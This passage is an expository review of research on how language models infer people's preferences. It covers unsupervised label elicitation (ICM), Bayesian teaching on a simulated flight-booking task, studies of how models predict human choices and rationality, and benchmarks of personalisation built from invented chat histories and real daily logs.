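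The most relevant result on general values comes from Alpaca, a dataset in which people choose the more helpful and harmless of two AI responses. A Llama model trained on ICM's labels agreed with the majority vote of four people 68.0% of the time, where chance is 50%. The same model agreed 65.5% of the time when trained on human labels, with one person's verdict for each pair, and 65.2% when trained on GPT-4o's labels. The advantage over human labels is small, but ICM used no human verdicts. The model had apparently learned enough from ordinary text about what people mean by "helpful" and "harmless" to do without them.

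The researchers thought their results looked too good, so they copied the data into a new file without the labels and ran the method again. One of them also reproduced the findings with different code on a Claude model. They had no access to Llama's original training data, so they couldn't rule out that it contained the benchmark answers.

A test on personal blogs suggests that models can infer some things about people more accurately than human labellers can. The task was to pick which of two posts was more likely to be by a man. Five people were right about 60% of the time, while a model trained on ICM's labels was right 79.7% of the time, almost as often as one trained on the true answers. If models can pick up patterns that people miss, human labels may understate what models can infer about people. But these patterns hold across many writers, so the model would mislabel a woman who writes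 the way men typically do.

Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a version of Claude. A pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet labelled which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers used these labels to train a *reward model*, a program that scores responses, and used that to train an assistant. They trained a second assistant in the same way from Anthropic's own high-quality human labels. The two assistants scored about equally well on average, though the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. The scores came from a separate reward model that Anthropic had built for Claude 4 Opus, so they reflect Anthropic's standards and may not match users' judgments.

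People still chose the words "helpful, harmless, and honest". Wen and colleagues expect people to keep writing the principles and to check that a model interprets them as intended. That check matters because a model's mistakes under ICM seem to be systematic. Models learned less well from randomly corrupted labels than from ICM's labels, even though both sets were equally accurate, probably because ICM's wrong labels still follow the model's own interpretation of the concept. If that interpretation differs from what people mean, ICM will reproduce the difference consistently, and the labels will look coherent.

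### Why the method can't find a personal taste

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM should fail. They imagined a person who likes poems about the sun. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and that poem was always the correct answer. The researchers told the Llama model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing.

The researchers say that the taste was not *salient* to the model, meaning that the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. The failure also has a simpler explanation, which is that nothing in ICM's input comes from the person whose taste it is supposed to find. If one reader loves poems about the sun and another hates them, ICM gets the same poems and the same instruction for both, so it has no way to tell whose taste to match.

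Similarly, if Ana finds blunt answers helpful and most people don't, the model's knowledge of what "helpful" usually means will lead it to the wrong answer for her. The Alpaca result can't reveal such errors because it compares the model with a majority vote, which measures shared judgement. People may reasonably differ in some of the 32% of cases where the model disagreed with the majority.

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical account of such methods. They argue that when a model improves without external supervision, the supervision comes from the pretrained model itself, which has learned from human writing which patterns of answers are likely. They define the *coherence* of a complete set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to all of them together. ICM optimises a closely related quantity,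 but it predicts each label from all the others, whereas the theory adds answers one at a time.

Their main theorem covers the case where someone has supplied N correct labels. It scores a set of answers by its accuracy on those labels, minus a penalty for being improbable. If the model gives the set a probability of 1 in 2ᵇ, the penalty is roughly √(b/N) when b is large. Suppose one set of answers has b = 25 and a more unusual one has b = 100. With 100 labels, the penalties are about 0.5 and 1.0, so the unusual set would have to be over 50 percentage points more accurate on the known labels to score higher. With 2,500 labels, it would need an advantage of only about 10 points. A set of answers that reflects a person's unusual taste can therefore score higher than a more typical set, but only if that person supplies enough labels.

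Qiu and colleagues prove that, among penalties of this general kind, the one with the best worst-case guarantee uses the probabilities closest to those that generated the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the best practical source of such probabilities. Their argument is reasonable for questions where most people agree. But for a question about one person's taste, the correct answers come from that person, and a model of people in general may be a poor approximation. The theorem also doesn't fully cover ICM, which uses no labels, and Qiu and colleagues only conjecture about when the method will work in that case.

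The theorem deals with the worst case, and a typical case would need far less evidence. Suppose a model estimates that one reader in a thousand chooses poems by whether they mention the sun, and a reader then picks the sun poem ten times in a row. Someone indifferent to the sun would do that about once in 1,024 tries, so the two explanations are about equally likely. After fifteen such choices, the sun explanation is more than thirty times as likely as the other. This assumes that the sun poems don't differ from the others in some other way, such as being more cheerful.

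A search for coherent labels can also find the wrong shared idea when it has no evidence from the person. In stress tests reported in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), researchers added a distracting feature to a set of maths problems. When the feature was sycophancy, or agreement with the user, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. For most methods, changes in punctuation lowered accuracy by less than five points, and changes in grammatical tense by less than two. The researchers suggest that sycophancy is more prominent to the model, so the methods are more likely to sort answers by it than by truth.

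Something similar could happen if a model were asked to find "good" news stories for Ana. The labels might follow political leaning, which seems from the same tests to be more prominent to models than factual correctness. Those labels would be consistent with each other and easy for the model to predict, but an outsider could detect the mistake by checking the labels against stories whose accuracy is known. If the labels did track accuracy, only Ana could show that she would sometimes rather read a funny story than a reliable one.

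## Experiments on inferring preferences from choices

It is hard to test whether a model has correctly inferred real people's preferences from their choices, because the researchers don't know those preferences themselves. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using simulated users, programs that choose according to a reward function the experimenters know. The experimenters could therefore check each inference and calculate how well an ideal observer would have done with the same evidence.

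### A booking assistant that has to learn

The test adapts the flight game from Lin and colleagues, but the user only makes choices and never describes a flight. A language model plays the booking assistant for five rounds. In each round, it sees the departure time, duration, number of stops and price of three flights and recommends one. The user then tells the model whether it was right and which flight was correct.

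Each user's reward function has four weights, one per feature, and each weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A weight of −1 on price means a strong preference for cheap flights, and 1 means a strong preference for expensive ones. The researchers tested the models on 624 of the 5⁴ = 625 possible users, leaving out the one who is indifferent to everything. Users who want long, expensive flights are as common as users who want short, cheap ones, so a model can't do well by guessing what most travellers like. Users always pick the flight with the highest score, and choose at random if there is a tie.

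After each round, the researchers showed the model 100 new sets of three flights and counted how often it picked the one the user would choose. The model got no feedback on these, and random guessing would be right a third of the time.

The standard of comparison is a program called the Bayesian Assistant. It holds a probability for each of the 624 reward functions and updates them all after every choice with Bayes' rule:

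P(θ | choice) = P(choice | θ) · P(θ) / P(choice)

Here θ is a reward function, P(θ) is its probability before the choice, and P(choice | θ) is the probability that a user with that reward function would make that choice. The program sets P(choice | θ) to 1 if θ gives the chosen flight the highest score and to 0 otherwise. An update therefore eliminates every reward function that would have led to a different choice and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add to 1. The program starts with all 624 reward functions equally likely. To recommend a flight, it averages the weights of the remaining reward functions by probability and picks the one that scores highest on those averages.

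### One update by hand

A smaller version of the task has two features, duration and price, which both range from 0 to 1. Each feature has a weight of −1, 0 or 1. That leaves eight possible users, each with a starting probability of 1/8.

In the first round, flight A is short and expensive (duration 0.2, price 0.8), flight B is long and cheap (0.8, 0.1), and flight C is in between (0.5, 0.3). The user picks A. Someone who wants short flights and ignores price, with weights (−1, 0), would score the flights at −0.2, −0.8 and −0.5 and pick A, so she stays on the list. Someone who wants short, cheap flights, with weights (−1, −1), would score them at −1.0, −0.9 and −0.8 and pick C, so the program removes her from the list.

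In the second round, the flights are D (0.3, 0.2), E (0.6, 0.9) and F (0.9, 0.5), and the user picks D.

| Weight on duration | Weight on price | Would pick in round 1 | Probability after round 1 | Would pick in round 2 | Probability after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | C | 0 | D | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | A | 1/4 | D | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | A | 1/4 | E | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | B | 0 | D | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | A | 1/4 | E | 0 |
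| 1 | −1 | B | 0 | F | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | B | 0 | F | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | A | 1/4 | E | 0 |

After the first round, the average weights are −0.25 for duration and 0.75 for price. These weights imply that the user probably likes paying more, which few people would infer from someone who bought a short, expensive flight. The program reaches this result because three of the four remaining users like high prices and it has no information that real travellers rarely do. It therefore wrongly recommends E in the second round. The user's choice of D then rules out everyone except the traveller who wants short flights and doesn't care about price.

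The full task has many more candidates, and five choices often don't settle which is right. Even the Bayesian Assistant reaches only 81%.

### How untrained models did

Qiu and colleagues tested eight models that had no special training for the task. They also recruited 720 people to play the assistant for 48 of the simulated users.

| Assistant | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after five rounds |
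|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

The small models learned almost nothing from four more choices. The largest Llama model did learn, but it was only as accurate after five rounds as the Bayesian Assistant was after one. People improved more than most of the models but still fell far short of the ideal. When they had little evidence, they tended to use simple rules, such as always recommending the cheapest flight.

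The researchers tried to improve the smaller Gemma model's accuracy by asking it to think step by step, by giving it plain numbers in place of times and prices, and by extending the conversation to 30 rounds. Its accuracy stayed between 36% and 39%. They then described to it, in words, what the Bayesian Assistant had inferred about the user, and it still scored 38%. So part of the failure was in applying preferences rather than inferring them, since the model couldn't reliably work out which flight matched the user's preferences even when it had a good description of them.

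### Training models on educated guesses

Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the small models on example conversations, ten for each simulated user. In *oracle teaching*, the assistant in the examples always recommends the flight the user wants. In *Bayesian teaching*, the examples come from the Bayesian Assistant, which is often wrong in the early rounds. The table gives accuracy after five rounds, including on two tasks not used in training.

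| Model | Training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | None | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| | Oracle | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| | Bayesian | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | None | 38% | 41% | 59% |
| | Oracle | 62% | 56% | 63% |
| | Bayesian | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | None | 37% | 36% | 43% |
| | Oracle | 53% | 48% | 66% |
| | Bayesian | 68% | 59% | 69% |

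The worked example suggests why a teacher that makes mistakes is better than one that doesn't. In the second round, the oracle would recommend D, which is correct, but nothing in the user's first choice pointed to D. A model trained on that answer has to match something it could not have worked out. The Bayesian Assistant's wrong answer, E, follows from the evidence, so a model can learn how to infer it.

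A teacher's mistakes don't help on their own. Gemma reached only 45% when the researchers made the oracle recommend a random wrong flight 40% of the time. The teacher's starting assumptions mattered less. Gemma still scored 66% when taught by a Bayesian Assistant that began with roughly the opposite of Gemma's own assumptions about travellers. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) tested the same trained Gemma models as part of a study of their internal activations. The Bayesian-taught model agreed with the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the oracle-taught model.

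The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, so improvement there is not very surprising. The more demanding shopping task uses descriptions of real products and simulated shoppers with goals such as a machine-washable shirt in size XL. A Bayesian program for shopping would be hard to write because shoppers can want so many different things, but the experiment did not need one. Models trained on flights reached around 70%, while models trained on shopping itself reached 81–84%. For Qwen, the three-point advantage of Bayesian over oracle teaching on this task could easily be due to chance.

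These gains show that training can teach small models to update on evidence, but a company that interviews its customers with an ordinary chatbot has usually not done that training.

### What models say about a user and what they recommend

An elicitation method often needs a description of the user as well as a prediction, so the researchers also asked each model questions such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" They turned the ratings into weights and used the Bayesian Assistant's formula to calculate the best flight. The next table compares these picks with the models' own.

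| Assistant | Direct recommendation | Calculated from stated beliefs | How often the two agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion, untrained | 37% | 48% | 46% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion, Bayesian teaching | 76% | 72% | 81% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion, untrained | 38% | 47% | 32% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion, Bayesian teaching | 75% | 72% | 81% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion, untrained | 37% | 34% | 21% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion, Bayesian teaching | 68% | 36% | 35% |
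| GPT-4.1 Mini | 42% | 50% | 44% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51% | 57% | 53% |
| People | 47% | 45% | 42% |

For most of the untrained models, picks based on their stated beliefs about the user were better than the picks they made directly, so they had learned something about the user that they failed to use. A system can instead have the model describe the user and ordinary software calculate the pick, as long as a simple formula can turn the description into a choice.

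After Bayesian teaching, Qwen recommended the right flight 68% of the time, but its ratings of the user's preferences led to the right flight only 36% of the time, which is close to guessing. Wang warns about this gap between predicting choices and explaining them, and here it appears in a setting where the right description is known. A company that tested this model on held-out choices and then used its descriptions to run a booking service would see acceptable test results but make poor bookings. However, numerical ratings are a narrow kind of description, and a model might do better or worse in prose.

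### When the users are people

The researchers also recruited 500 people to act as users. Each person rated how much they cared about each feature and then chose one flight from each of five sets of three. The untrained models did well from the start, which they had not done with simulated users, but they did not improve as they saw more choices.

The models did well because real travellers have similar tastes. Most people want cheap flights, and a model can guess that before seeing any choices. To check this, the researchers went back to simulated users but kept only those whose preferences matched what real participants had said. Untrained Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to about 60%. It did worse the further a simulated user's preferences were from its initial assumptions. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), a summary of the work, describes the problem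 as a reliance on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

With real travellers, the untrained models mostly reproduced the population baseline. Such a model is of little use to a traveller who will pay extra to leave in the evening, no matter how many flights she books.

The Bayesian Assistant and the models with Bayesian teaching did worse with people than with simulated users, because people's choices often contradicted their ratings. Participants were told to choose in line with their stated preferences and had to think for at least 30 seconds before each choice, but they picked the flight that their ratings implied only about 60% of the time. The formula may cause some of these contradictions, because it gives the same weights to two people who both say they strongly prefer cheap flights and short flights, even if one would pay $200 to save three hours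 and the other wouldn't.

Inconsistent choices are especially damaging to the Bayesian Assistant because it cannot restore a reward function once it has ruled it out. If the traveller in the worked example had picked B by accident in the first round, the program would have eliminated her true preferences. The models trained with Bayesian teaching handled inconsistent choices better, and they were more accurate than the Bayesian Assistant with human users. A Bayesian program that allowed for occasional mistakes, as the Bradley–Terry model does, would be a fairer comparison.

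### Do models expect people to be too rational?

To infer preferences from choices, a model needs some idea of how people choose. Liu and colleagues tested this with 9,831 gambling problems from an existing dataset, each answered by at least fifteen people. A typical problem might offer $5 for certain or a 60% chance of $10. The gamble's *expected value* is the probability of winning times the payoff, or $6, so someone who only wanted to maximise average winnings would take it, but many people would rather have the certain $5.

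Researchers asked five models from 2024 to predict what a person would choose. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o overestimated how closely people follow the rule of always taking the higher expected value. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with that rule, where 1 would be perfect agreement, while people's actual choices had a correlation of 0.48.

GPT-4o's step-by-step predictions were still informative, and their correlation with people's actual choices was 0.61. Without step-by-step reasoning, that correlation was 0.48, and the predictions' correlation with expected value was only 0.28. Reasoning therefore made GPT-4o better at predicting people's choices but also made it exaggerate how rational people are. For three other models, reasoning improved the correlation with people's choices but increased the average squared error. The step-by-step answers hardly varied when the researchers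 repeated a question, so they amounted to a prediction that everyone would choose the same way, although people were often split. GPT-4o's answers were closer to people's actual choices when the researchers asked it to predict the choices of monkeys.

This kind of error can distort inferences about what someone wants. If a shopper buys an overpriced warranty because she overestimates how often toasters break, a model that assumes people calculate carefully might infer that she cares enormously about always having a working toaster.

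In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested how models infer preferences from choices. They used a task from an earlier psychology study, in which participants saw 47 choices that another person had made between groups of sweets. Participants ranked the choices by how strongly each one suggested that the person liked a particular sweet, X. For example, taking X alone instead of two other sweets suggests a strong liking for X, while taking X when nothing else was on offer suggests very little. The models compared the 47 choices two at a time, and the researchers built a ranking from the results.

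With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking. In a version with electric shocks instead of sweets, where people have to reason about which option someone is avoiding, the correlation was 0.87. Without step-by-step reasoning, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.51.

The participants and GPT-4o both guessed how much a stranger liked X, and the 0.97 correlation measures how closely their guesses matched. It doesn't show whether the guesses were right, because the experiment had no record of how much the stranger actually liked X. A model that guessed more accurately than the participants would have scored lower.

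People's guesses about each other seem to be biased. The participants' rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with those of a mathematical model of a nearly rational chooser, although real choices between gambles are much less rational. Liu and colleagues conclude that language models share a human tendency to overestimate other people's rationality. The conclusion is plausible, but it combines results from two different tasks. Nobody asked people to predict the choices in the 9,831 gambling problems, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o overestimates human rationality more or less than a person would.

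### What has changed with newer models

None of the models in these two studies had been trained to reason at length before answering, as most leading models now are. Such training seems to make a large difference to how well models calculate updated probabilities. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested models on a game of twenty questions and on an invented world of proteins, where the experimenters set the probabilities and could calculate the right answer. Models that did not reason broke Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities in the simpler version of the protein world and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could run code, they came close to the right answer even in problems that have no exact formula.

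The flight task is similar arithmetic, with a list of 624 candidate reward functions and a rule for eliminating them. A current reasoning model that could run code would probably come close to 81% if it recognised this. With real travellers, someone would still have to decide which reward functions to consider and estimate how often people make mistakes.

Small models still do badly without training. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (Hwang, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, none larger than 9 billion parameters, on a version of the flight task with up to 25 interactions per user. The untrained models scored between 40% and 42%, about the same as the small models of two years earlier. Asking them to write down and revise hypotheses about the user raised scores to 42–48%, and training them to use those hypotheses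 raised scores to 62–76%. These results are weak evidence about the largest models.

*BayesBench* (2026) tested seven open models and found that larger models were better at working out what type of user they were talking to. Their predictions were still poorly calibrated, meaning the probabilities they gave did not match the evidence. In a task about biased coins, larger models sometimes became far too confident.

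*Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) provides the best recent evidence about real choices. It uses seven datasets on decisions such as which car to buy or how to travel across London. Most are surveys, but the London data record real trips. A language model first estimates a new user's trade-offs in familiar units, such as how many Swiss francs a commuter would pay to save an hour. An estimate of 30 francs means that each extra minute of travel counts the same as half a franc on the fare. Ordinary software then uses these estimates as a starting guess and updates them with Bayes' rule after each choice.

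This combination was up to 18 percentage points more accurate than showing a language model the same past choices and asking it to predict the next one, and it was not significantly worse on any dataset. The result fits the earlier finding about stated beliefs, but it involves real people. It suggests that, at least on these datasets, a model's general knowledge is more useful when other software does the updating.

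Most of the benefit came from knowledge of people in general. On most of the datasets, the starting guess was almost as good when the model had only a description of the decision and no information about the user. By one measure, Arcanjo and colleagues found that this guess was as useful as survey data from between six and forty people. The models were also badly overconfident. When the researchers asked for a plausible range around each estimate, they had to widen the ranges about sixteenfold before the software could learn properly from a user's choices.

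There is less evidence on rationality. No one seems to have published a rerun of the gambling or sweets experiments on current reasoning models, but two related studies give mixed results. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) gave GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, details such as a person's age and income and asked them to predict that person's choices between lotteries. Both models predicted more caution than people showed, though o1-mini was closer. Overestimating caution is a different mistake from expecting everyone to maximise average winnings, so models may not always be wrong in the same direction.

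*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) tested how well models imitate people's attitudes and behaviour around online security. Newer and larger models were not consistently better, and extended reasoning did not improve GPT-5's results. The paper suggests that stronger models may give idealised answers, which would poorly predict the behaviour of people who reuse passwords and ignore warnings.

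Other studies examine what models choose for themselves, not what they infer about people's preferences. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and three other models accepted a gamble 94–99.9% of the time when it had the higher expected value, and at most 10% when it had the lower. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models with reasoning switched on made more rational choices than models without it. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave older models classic psychology problems in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, and found that larger and more advanced ones gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences but more rational answers to questions about probability and forecasting.

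These results don't show how the models would predict people's choices. A model that always takes the better gamble may still predict that many people won't. GPT-4o, however, followed expected value closely both when choosing and when predicting. When Liu and colleagues asked it to choose as if it were a participant, the correlation with expected value was 0.90, nearly as high as for its predictions. To find out whether this holds for current models, researchers would have to ask them to predict people's choices between new gambles, since the original dataset came out in 2021 and its answers may have been in the training data.

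## Benchmarks built from conversations, daily records and interviews

In the flight experiments, models saw a few numbers and a clear record of choices. An assistant in everyday use has a messier record, such as months of chat in which a user complains about the gym but never says what exercise she likes. Some benchmarks use invented users to imitate such records. Others use data from real people, which gives more convincing evidence but makes the right answer harder to establish.

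### Preferences planted in conversations

A *planted preference* is one that benchmark designers write into a user's history so that they know the right answer. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces REALPREF, a benchmark with 1,000 preferences planted in the chat histories of 100 invented users. It includes 300 more that never appear in the chats but follow from the others. GPT-4.1 wrote most of the benchmark's material.

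Each planted preference comes in four versions. For example, a user might prefer dance classes to the gym. In the plainest version she says so, and in the second she mentions it during a conversation about something else. In the third she only hints at it, for instance by wondering how people drag themselves onto a treadmill every day. The fourth spreads the evidence over several conversations, in which she plans to try the gym, later admits she can't stick to it, and finally says she has joined a dance class and feels great. The model then has to answer a question such as how she could stay active in her free time. The researchers wrote the questions so that a sensible answer given without knowing the preference would probably go against it.

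An invented conversation may not convey the preference its writer intended. To check this, the researchers ran an "Easy Test", in which people read only the relevant conversation and answered a multiple-choice question about it. They were right 98% of the time for the hints and 96% for the spread-out experiences. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did about as well. The conversations therefore do convey the preferences, and a model's failures on the full benchmark have another cause.

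In a "Blind Test", Gemini answered the same kind of question without seeing any conversation and was right 56.3% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The options themselves revealed the answer. For example, if a user dislikes gym workouts, the three wrong options are all gym workouts, so the correct option, a dance class, stands out. Reading the conversation therefore raised Gemini's score by about 40 points, although a comparison with chance would suggest about 70. True-or-false questions about a single option mostly avoid this problem. Gemini scored 54.6% on those without the conversation, close to the 50% expected by chance.

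The full benchmark mixes the evidence with unrelated chat. In one test, the evidence was spread out and the chat history was about 37,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). On a sample of the true-or-false questions, GPT-5 mini answered 81.5% correctly and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 67.9%. Gemini had scored 95.2% when given only the relevant conversation. These are different models, but the gap suggests that finding the evidence is harder than interpreting it.

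Guo and colleagues also had models write free answers, and another model scored from 1 to 5 how well each answer took account of the preference. When software fetched the five most relevant past exchanges, Qwen3-235B averaged 4.45 for preferences stated plainly but only 3.70 for those shown through spread-out experiences. With a memory program that summarises information about the user as conversations go on, the scores were 4.48 and 4.29. GPT-5 mini wrote those summaries, so some of the improvement may come from having a second model read the history. The pattern still makes sense, because a search for the most relevant exchange can't find a preference that no single exchange contains.

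Adding one sentence that asked the model to recall the user's preferences improved the answers. With this reminder, several models scored higher on the 300 unstated preferences than they did on the planted ones without it. These models could infer the preferences but usually didn't use them unless asked.

### Taking away the reward for stereotypes

REALPREF was designed to include unusual preferences that still suit each invented person. This gives an advantage to a model that knows which kinds of people like which kinds of things. *Arbitrary Preference Mappings* (*APM*; Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) removes that advantage by linking people to preferences at random.

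Each simulated user has a trait that shows in how they write, such as enthusiasm or anxiety. Each also wants answers in a certain style, such as persuasive or casual. A hidden table of numbers, C, connects the two:

p = C·a

Here a lists the user's traits and p lists how much the user wants each style, with negative numbers for styles the user wants to avoid. A judge model scores how strongly an answer y shows each style j, written Jⱼ(y), and the answer's reward is

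r = p₁J₁(y) + p₂J₂(y) + … + p₁₀J₁₀(y)

The researchers draw a new C for each run, with positive and negative signs equally likely. Suppose a model assumes that enthusiastic people enjoy persuasive answers, and the judge gives its answers 8 for persuasiveness. The model scores +8 in runs where enthusiastic users want persuasion and −8 in runs where they want to avoid it, so its average is zero.

In the proof, each term in the expected reward has the form E[Cⱼᵢ·aᵢ·Jⱼ(y)]. If the answer doesn't depend on C, this equals E[Cⱼᵢ]·E[aᵢ·Jⱼ(y)], which is zero because E[Cⱼᵢ] is zero. A judge's bias toward long or formal answers doesn't change the result, because it is multiplied by zero too. Spohn and colleagues state the theorem for systems that ignore the user's history, but the proof also covers a system that reads the history and falls back on a stereotype, since neither the history nor the stereotype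 depends on C.

A user's own messages therefore contain no information about what she wants. A system can learn the connection only from the reactions of 4,000 training users, and must then recognise which of them a new user resembles. This is more like recommending films than listening well to someone, and a chatbot meeting the user for the first time could not pass the test however well it understood her.

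The researchers compared each personalised answer with an ordinary one. The table converts their ratios of wins to losses into approximate percentages of comparisons won, ignoring ties.

| System | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Qwen 3.5, 27 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 50% | 51% |
| Model sees answers that similar users liked and disliked | 50% | 54% |
| Model sees summaries of similar users' preferences | 49% | 54% |
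| Separate classifier predicts the style | 58% | 64% |
| Model is told the right style | 62% | 74% |

Even a model given the right style won only about three in four comparisons, partly because short factual questions leave little room for style. The best realistic system used a small classifier to infer the preference and the language model only to write the response. It won about 69% of comparisons when given four past messages from each user instead of two. Showing the language model other users' preferences and having it infer the rest did little better than no personalisation.

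Spohn and colleagues also told Qwen 3.5 to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user. On a scale from 1 to 10, a judge model's average rating of how personalised the answers were rose from 1.90 to 8.89, although its rating of their overall quality fell from 8.06 to 6.46. When the judge had a randomly chosen user profile to check the answers against, the personalisation rating rose only from 4.87 to 5.48. A score that rewarded each style half the time and penalised it the other half barely changed, from 5.52 to 5.42, where 5.5 is the midpoint. Using one model to grade how personal another model's answers feel could therefore easily reward a friendly manner.

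### When the history is about something else

A person's history often contains nothing about the topic at hand. *VIBE-BENCH* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests models on such cases, using 3,504 invented people and 12,239 conversations about their jobs and hobbies. In the first task, the person describes something distressing and the model suggests a way of coping that suits their personality, which the conversations reveal indirectly. The right answer is based on published research on which coping strategies go with which traits. In the second task, the model infers the person's occupation and judges whether their hobbies fit the interests that psychologists associate with that job.

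The first four rows below are averages over six models. The last is an average over six models, most of them smaller, that the researchers trained on examples.

| What the model received | Right coping strategy | Right about job and hobbies |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 21.5% | 50.0% |
| The full history | 18.4% | 60.8% |
| A summary of the user | 24.2% | 62.2% |
| Past messages most similar in meaning | 22.7% | 55.7% |
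| Training on examples | 18.0% | 84.0% |

Half the job-and-hobby pairs match, so guessing gives 50% in the last column. No method helped much on the coping task, and using the full history made results slightly worse.

Two small models trained to name each person's main trait were right over 96% of the time, so identifying personality was not the obstacle. More direct information about the person raised accuracy on the coping task by only two to four points. Models apparently could not match each trait to the strategy the benchmark expected. Training on worked explanations that spelled out the connection raised accuracy by 44 points.

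It is doubtful that a model should make that connection. The correct answers come from research on averages, and many people with a given trait cope differently. Jiang and colleagues say that these patterns are weak starting assumptions and should never override what a person says. A model with a perfect score on the coping task would be applying the average to everyone, which is useless in APM because the mappings there are random. A low score on the coping task is therefore poor evidence that a model can't understand an individual.

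### Preferences applied in the wrong place

Every question in REALPREF concerns the preference it tests, so a model can only improve its score by mentioning what it knows about the user. In real requests, a known preference may not suit the situation. For example, Ana's assistant may have noticed that she likes blunt, jokey messages, but that style would be inappropriate in a message to her landlord about a late payment. Researchers call it *over-personalisation* when a model applies a preference that the situation rules out.

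Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, gave models a request and several preferences, only some of which were relevant. They first asked the models which preferences applied, then asked them to answer the request. GPT-5.4 scored from 1 to 10 how strongly the answer reflected the relevant preferences and the irrelevant ones. The table covers preferences that the models had to infer from earlier conversation.

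| Model | Rejected an unsuitable preference when asked | Suitable preferences in the answer | Unsuitable preferences in the answer | Unsuitable preferences, with the decision made separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3, 8 billion parameters | 68% | 6.0 | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| Ministral 3, 14 billion | 66% | 6.4 | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion | 75% | 7.2 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 74% | 7.0 | 6.8 | 4.9 |

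The models usually recognised an unsuitable preference when asked about it, but their answers reflected unsuitable preferences about as strongly as suitable ones. This difference between recognising and answering was larger when users had stated their preferences outright. On one set of stated preferences, Gemma rejected 99% of the unsuitable ones but scored 9.4 out of 10 for including them in its answers.

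To find the cause, Jang and colleagues compared three versions of the same prompt. All three asked the model to decide which preferences applied. One stopped there, one also asked for a fixed phrase, "Task completed.", and one also asked for a full answer to the request. The researchers measured the model's leaning at the moment of decision as

s = log P(apply) − log P(suppress)

For the inferred preferences, telling a model that it would have to write an answer raised its average s by between 0.5 and 1.4, which multiplies the odds of applying a preference by roughly 1.7 to 4.3. The fixed phrase had no such effect. The models still ranked suitable preferences above unsuitable ones about as well as before, but they were more likely to say yes overall.

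The last column of the table shows the results when the researchers had the model decide in a separate step and then gave it its own decisions to follow. This helped a lot with stated preferences, where Gemma's figure fell from 9.4 to 1.1. It helped less with inferred ones, perhaps because the models' decisions about those were less accurate. None of these models is among the strongest available in late 2026. Still, a reminder like the one that helped in REALPREF could make over-personalisation worse, and a benchmark in which every preference is relevant would not reveal it.

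### Weeks of real daily life

*Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) introduced JARVIS-Bench, a benchmark built from real people's daily records. Seventy volunteers recorded their meals, work, sleep, shopping and entertainment in a phone app, with photographs and notes on their mood. The researchers kept the 42 who logged 28 to 44 days, finished a survey and approved the final version of their record. The survey had 100 four-option questions about everyday preferences, and the researchers tested how well 54 models could predict the answers.

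Each model did this under five conditions, which differed in how much it knew about the person.

| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 35.0% | 35.4% | 33.0% |
| First 14 days of the log | 51.2% | 50.0% | 38.2% |
| Full log | 55.0% | 54.0% | 38.2% |
| Full log and a persona | 58.9% | 57.2% | 44.5% |
| Full log, persona and a summary based on the survey | 73.2% | 70.0% | 51.4% |

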